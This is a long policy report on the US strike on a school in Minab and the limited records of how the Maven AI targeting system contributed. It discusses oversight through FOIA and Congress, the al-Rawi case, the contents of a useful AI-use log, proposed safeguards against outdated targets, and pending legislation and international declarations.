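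A requester can sue, and by law, judges must decide the matter afresh, with the burden of proof on the agency. In national security cases, however, judges give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements. The federal appeals court in Washington has asked only whether the harm officials predict appears "logical or plausible". Judges defer partly because they know less about intelligence than the officials do, and because a wrongful release can't be undone. But those officials may work for the department that made the mistake, and the requester has to argue about a document without having read it.

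Lawsuits can still succeed. The New York Times obtained more than 1,000 of the military's civilian casualty assessments after filing requests from 2017 onwards and suing the Pentagon, and it published its findings at the end of 2021. A similar delay would make the Minab records public around 2031. The act also requires agencies only to search for existing records, not to create new ones to answer a question, and this limit is particularly important for AI.

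### What Congress can do

Most congressional requests about Minab have been letters, which have no legal force. Republicans controlled both houses throughout 2026, so the Democrats who signed the letters could not issue subpoenas on their own.

Congress has more leverage when it can withhold money. In June, senators from both parties added a provision to the annual defence bill that would limit Hegseth's office to 25 percent of its travel funds until the Pentagon submitted "unredacted civilian harm investigations". These covered Minab and three strikes in Yemen, and the supporting documents were also required. ABC News reports that the bill would also withhold travel money until the Pentagon released unedited video of the boat strikes. Lawmakers had already pressed for such video in the previous year's bill, which suggests that such pressure does not always work.

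A provision in a Senate bill has no effect until both houses pass the bill and the president signs it. Even then, the provision would give the investigations to Congress, not the public. Lawmakers normally may not reveal what they read in classified documents. The senators' July letter instead asked for an unclassified account that anyone could read.

Democrats will have more power to obtain the findings when they take over the House in January 2027. Robert Garcia, who is expected to lead its Oversight Committee, promised to start a series of investigations quickly, according to PBS News' *Rep. Garcia says voters gave Democrats a mandate to pursue accountability* (2026). Adam Smith, who wants to chair the Armed Services Committee again, has called for closer scrutiny of military operations abroad, Sampson reports in *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*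 (2026). House committees can issue subpoenas without the Senate's agreement and can question officials under oath about when they received the findings and who decided to wait.

A subpoena can still fail if the administration resists. Congress can refer an official for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The House can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but that is slow. It subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after a new administration had taken office. A committee that starts in January 2027 has two years before its subpoenas expire at the end of that Congress.

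### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and the missing record

These obstacles all concern records that exist. But the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, suggests that even people with full access to the official investigation might be unable to determine what part AI played in a strike.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that killed three Americans in Jordan. One of the strikes hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi. His brother Anmar, a nurse, identified his remains. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls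 this the first such public statement about individual US strikes.

The military accepted that it had killed a civilian. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) lists an air strike that killed one man in Al Qaim, Iraq, that night. It does not name him, but the date and other details match al-Rawi's case. Aircraft sensors had recorded the strike clearly in good weather. The unit that assessed the strike did not interview witnesses or visit the site, and the published summary does not mention AI.

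In January 2025 the family received a condolence letter that did not explain how he had died. The Department of Defense later wrote that it was considering a payment. Anmar al-Rawi told Airwars that the family had not received any money.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

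These answers conflict if the first means that investigators looked for AI and ruled it out, but not if they never looked, because a file that does not cover the question will contain no indication either way. Airwars supports the second reading. Its staff have reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that explored the technology used to choose the target.

Airwars concludes that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on AI, but the quoted answer concerns only one strike and one official's remark, and a spokesperson may not have had access to the targeting files. The case also does not show that AI made an error. AI may have had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death, or, if the car was the intended target, the software may have identified it correctly and the mistake was to fire with someone standing nearby. Still, two years after an official publicly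 credited AI with helping to find the targets, the military could not say whether it had helped to find this target.

A record like this can disappear without anyone hiding it. Suppose a model marks a vehicle in a drone image. An analyst agrees and copies the coordinates into a target folder, and the officers who read the folder see a vehicle that an analyst has confirmed. After the strike, the assessment team asks whether civilians died and whether a US weapon killed them. The team can answer both questions without knowing who or what first noticed the vehicle, so nobody records it.

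The military has some ways of tracking its use of AI. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label would help investigators only if it stayed attached to the information in the target folder. Cameron Stanley's sworn statement that AI helped strike 2,000 targets in Iran also implies that somebody can count them. If that number came from records of individual strikes, the Pentagon should be able to check whether the school was among them. If it came from multiplying an average or from counting everything that passed through Maven, investigators could learn little from it about any one target.

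### What a usable log would record

To answer the questions about Minab or al-Rawi, investigators would need a log with these entries:

| What to record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| One identifying number shared by the target folder, the mission and any later report of harm | Whether a particular death came from a strike that AI had helped to plan |
| Each AI tool used, with its version and settings | Whether the same software would make the same mistake again |
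| The data each tool received, with dates and sources | Whether Maven received the school's old label, and whether the database warnings came with it |
| What the tool produced, such as a new target, a ranking or a choice of weapon | Whether AI proposed the school or only sorted an existing list |
| Which checks ran, which did not, and what warnings appeared | Whether the software looked for a problem and found none, or never looked |
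| What each person opened, changed, dismissed or approved, and when | Whether anyone saw a warning or a recent photograph |
| An unalterable copy of the target record at the moment of approval | What the commander had in front of them, even if someone corrected the database later |

The entry on checks is the easiest to overlook because software normally records what it does, not what it fails to do. A log that recorded only warnings would have no entry for the school, and investigators could assume that the intelligence had been checked, the same mistake made by staff who reportedly counted on Maven to flag old intelligence. The log would need to include an entry showing that the record's age was not checked.

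Storing the logs should not be a problem. At 200 megabytes per target, an invented but generous figure for text, user actions and a few images, logs for 13,000 targets would take up 2.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Connecting the logs of separate systems would be harder, especially when some belong to contractors. Secrecy is a better objection, since a full log would reveal how US forces find targets. But the military could keep the log classified and still publish a line for each acknowledged civilian death, stating whether AI had proposed the target, ranked it or checked for civilians nearby.

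Even a complete log would leave some questions open. It could show that an officer had a file open for six minutes, but not whether the officer read it. It also could not show what staff would have done without the software, so investigators would still have to interview them. To see what the staff saw, investigators would need to run the school's record through the February version of Maven again. Engineers have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, so this is possible only if somebody saved that version and its data.

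## Which proposed changes would have prevented the Minab strike?

The school would probably have survived if, before the war, somebody had checked every fixed target against a source outside the targeting database and kept any target with a mismatch off the strike list until a person resolved it. That source could have been a public map, a recent photograph or a civilian harm specialist. Most of the measures now before Congress would instead help investigators explain a wrongful strike or help the Pentagon avoid repeating one, and few of them would have prevented this one.

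The verdicts in the table are judgments. They assume the press accounts are right that the label was outdated, that commanders bypassed warnings and that staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence.

| Proposal | Would it have spared the school? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven checks intelligence for inconsistencies | Possibly, depending on what it compares | Added after the strike |
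| Automatic comparison with public maps and recent images | Very probably, if a mismatch held the target back | Proposed by some targeting experts |
| Expiry dates on database entries | Probably, if expired entries left the target list | No adoption reported |
| Displays of a record's age and source | Doubtful | No adoption reported |
| Minimum review time | Doubtful by itself | Requested by an advocacy group |
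| Second reviewer with separate sources | Probably | No adoption reported |
| Training on real failures | Doubtful | General training rules in the House text |
| Civilian harm team with power to halt a target | Probably | A few posts refilled, no such power reported |
| Logs of AI use | No | In the Senate committee's bill |
| Independent testing | Possibly, if it covered old records | Evaluation bodies authorised but not set up |
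| Pause and outside audit after grave harm | No, but it might prevent the next strike | Proposed |
| Deadlines for publishing reviews | No | Senate provision would withhold travel money |

### Checks by software

The function that engineers have since added to Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence might not have flagged the school. If it compares the database entry with the target folder, it would have found the same military label in both, because analysts build the folder partly from the entry. If it compares the entry with a recent image, the image would have shown a playground and a yard full of children. Nobody has said publicly which sources the function uses or what share of outdated records it catches.

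According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope for software that automatically compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and passes anomalies to a person. Public maps had reportedly marked the Minab building as a school for more than a decade, so this check would very probably have found it. The check would also take little analyst time. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed half an hour to clear each one, the false alarms would take 25 hours.

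However, public maps have gaps, especially in small towns, and users can edit some of them. Iran could label a missile depot as a school and delay an attack until somebody looked at a photograph. It would be worse if a reviewer saw no school on the map and concluded that there was none. Sending coordinates to a public website could also reveal the target list, so the military would need its own copy of the map.

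Expiry dates would deal with the old record more directly. Since commanders reportedly bypassed the databases' existing warnings, an expiry date would have helped only if it had removed the entry from the target list until someone renewed it. A building should also stop being a target when its military label expires, but a school must keep its protection even if its label is out of date.

The peacetime workload may be modest. If a command had 20,000 fixed sites and an analyst needed 15 minutes to recheck each one every year (both figures are invented), the work would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. Sites that had changed would take longer. Busy analysts might renew entries without checking them, which would be worse than leaving them expired, because an old label would then carry a new date.

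A display of a record's age needs at least two dates: when someone last edited the entry and when someone last confirmed what the building was used for. An analyst can correct a coordinate, and so update the edit date, without learning anything about the building. Maven's map reportedly outlines schools and other no-strike sites in blue, but it can outline only those in its data. In the Minab case, commanders reportedly knew that much of the data was old, so showing another date would probably have changed little.

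### Would another automated check deepen the dependence?

People who expect a new software check to find errors may search less carefully themselves. Whether the school would be safer overall depends on how good the check is and how much human effort it replaces.

Suppose again that a list of 1,000 targets has ten wrong entries. Reviewers working without an automated check catch half and miss five. Now add software that catches a share s of the wrong entries, while reviewers catch a share h of those the software misses. The expected number that get through is

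10 × (1 − s) × (1 − h)

| Software catches (s) | Reviewers catch (h) | Wrong entries that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 40% | 50% | 3 |
| 40% | 10% | 5.4 |

If reviewers become so relaxed that they catch only 10 percent of the errors the software misses, the software has to catch about 44 percent of all errors to match the old result. A good software check is therefore worth adding even if it makes reviewers less careful, but a mediocre one can let more errors through than before. The Pentagon cannot know whether the check it added to Maven helps without measuring the share of errors the software catches and the share of the rest that reviewers catch. It has not published either figure.

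Designers can limit the damage by making the software show what it did not check. For the school, Maven could have displayed "present use not confirmed" instead of nothing. They could also keep targets without a recent confirmation off the list by default, unless a named officer puts them back. That officer could still approve a hundred targets at once without scrutiny, but would have to do so actively.

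### People with time, separate sources and the power to stop

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to both armed services committees in June, asking Congress to require that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Information matters more than time in the Minab case, because a reviewer with an extra half hour and the same folder would still have seen the building described as military.

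A minimum review time would also require many reviewers at the pace the military wants. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials have publicly set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If each decision needed half an hour of human review, 500 people would have to be reviewing at all times. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts could review 480 targets a day, so the first day's list would have taken them just over two days. Staff could defeat a timer by leaving a file open while doing something else. A better rule would require the reviewer to attach a dated image and write down what it shows about the building's current use.

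An independent second reviewer could do this if the reviewer starts from images, maps and local sources and sees the database label only afterwards. Otherwise the second reading mostly repeats the first. But qualified reviewers are hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely fill the posts as early as 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. That is fair, but a command without trained targeting staff will struggle to do so.

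Training on real failures such as Kunduz, Kabul and Minab would cost little, and staff who had studied Minab would at least know that the absence of a warning from Maven does not prove that a target is valid. In Skitka's experiments, though, teaching people about automation bias did not help them notice problems the aid had failed to flag, which is the kind of error that mattered at Minab. Exercises with deliberately outdated records might work better, because staff would have to find the errors themselves and the command would learn what share they catch.

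Restored civilian harm teams would have had a good chance of finding the school if they had begun mapping before the war and had not relied on the targeting database. Commanders could still have ignored an adviser's memo, so the teams would also need the power to place a temporary hold on a target. A commander who wanted to lift the hold would have to give a written reason. Some holds would certainly be mistaken. Everyone else might also stop looking for schools because the teams exist.

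### The danger of slower targeting

The military objects that delay can also get people killed. A missile launcher that US forces leave alone for an hour may fire at a base or a city. According to The Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot who receives a warning half an hour late may already be within range of the threat. Slower strikes could also prolong a war, and longer wars tend to kill more civilians.

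Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, makes a more moderate version of the argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026). He thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but warns that controls could constrain it needlessly and that officials may be slow to loosen them as the technology improves.

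These are good reasons not to impose one waiting period on every strike, but much weaker reasons to skip checking a building. Warning a pilot quickly does not require approving a fixed target quickly, and a rule that holds strikes on unconfirmed buildings could exempt launchers altogether. Surprise is the hardest part of the objection to answer, because a depot that survives the first day may be empty on the second. But the United States chose when to start the war, so it could have checked the buildings first or left the unchecked ones for later. Any exemption would need oversight, because staff in a hurry would be tempted to label ordinary buildings as time-sensitive.

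Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, doubts that speed wins wars. He told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war in Iran has not proved them right. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This weakens the claim that every hour saved was worth its risks, though it doesn't prove that slower targeting would have gone better.

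### Logs, tests and pauses

A log of AI use would not have prevented the strike, but engineers could have used it afterwards to find what needed repair. Deadlines for publishing reviews also help indirectly, because officers can't learn from a report that the Pentagon withholds.

Independent testing could have helped at an earlier stage, but only with the right test. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund testing centres at universities and federally funded research institutes, with part of the work done outside the Pentagon. The centres would compare software with human analysts on classified data, try to provoke fabricated answers and retest every new version. These tests would not necessarily reveal that Maven ignores old records. Their proposal to measure how carefully operators scrutinise recommendations at wartime speed comes closer to the right test, particularly if testers included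 outdated entries.

The Pentagon has little capacity for such work. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. They argue that good testing would speed up the adoption of military AI, because commanders adopt tools they trust.

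*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Brian Hudson, 2026) proposes the most forceful measure. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would suspend the relevant system in comparable missions, commission an independent review of the data and approvals, and explain the system's role to the public. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features once failures pass an agreed limit.

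Such a rule is designed to apply only after a strike has caused harm, so it would not have protected the first victims. It could still have helped on 1 March, when US forces had a long campaign ahead of them and some Pentagon personnel already knew that the United States had hit a school. If an outdated record caused the strike, other records on the list were probably outdated too.

Deciding what to suspend is difficult in practice. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so switching it off would have halted much of the campaign or forced staff to return to methods they no longer practised, with the same bad database. It would be better to pause only strikes on fixed buildings until someone has confirmed what each building is now used for. The prospect of a pause also gives commanders a reason to dispute or overlook reports of civilian deaths, so someone outside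 the command should decide when the evidence is credible.

### What Congress has done

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the latest in force, authorised a sandbox for testing AI, a team to evaluate it and a committee to oversee it. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had set up none of these by August 2026, although all three deadlines had passed.

The bill for 2027 is more relevant to targeting. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as published in May 2026, would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09. The update would have to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, explicitly including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". On its most natural reading, the directive does not cover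 Maven, and the update would close that gap. The new policies would have to include requirements for testing, training, auditability and human intervention, but the Pentagon would decide how strict to make them. The bill explicitly allows the Pentagon to keep all current programmes running while it writes the policies.

The same text would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and protect people who report in good faith. After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before it continued using the system. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring the Pentagon to stop using a system, but it applies only if a department official classifies the incident as serious enough.

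The Minab strike might not qualify as an incident. The main definition covers an event in which an AI system "causes unintended operational, safety, or security harm", and the Pentagon could argue that an old record caused the harm. The definition of a reportable weakness is broader and includes a "systemic issue" in an AI system or related component. Under that wording, an analyst could perhaps have reported before the war that Maven was drawing on outdated records. Such a report could have prevented the strike if someone had acted on it.

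By contrast, another section of the House Armed Services Committee text sets the goal of making new AI models available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out what they miss.

The Senate committee's version is more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this version would require records of target selection data and logic, ways for operators to intervene, realistic testing, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential military skills. However, the committee largely supports wider use of AI, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for the testing by two-thirds.

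Neither version is law. The House passed its bill, including the incident programme, on 22 July, MeriTalk reported. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged lawmakers to add strong AI rules. No compromise text had been reported by early December.

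The Pentagon may act before Congress does. Liang notes that President Trump ordered it on 5 June to rewrite Directive 3000.09, in a memorandum that also called for removing barriers to rapid deployment. ARI points out that the department can change the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. A law would be harder to undo, but if it left the details to the Pentagon, it would protect schools only as well as the Pentagon's own rules do.

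### International talks

No binding treaty deals specifically with AI decision support. The longest-running talks, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern autonomous weapons. A treaty on such weapons would probably not cover a system that recommends a building for an officer to approve.

Broader discussions do include such systems, but they have produced only voluntary commitments. The UN General Assembly opened a debate on military AI in December 2024. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross recommended reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending AI systems when their reliability or legality is in doubt. In February 2026, about three weeks before the Minab strike, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI, but the United States and China did not.

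The United States had gone further in 2023, when it launched a political declaration that more than 50 countries have since joined. The declaration covers decision support and calls for AI tools to have well-defined uses, and for training that helps users understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. The United States had therefore already accepted, at least on paper, that staff should know what Maven does not check.
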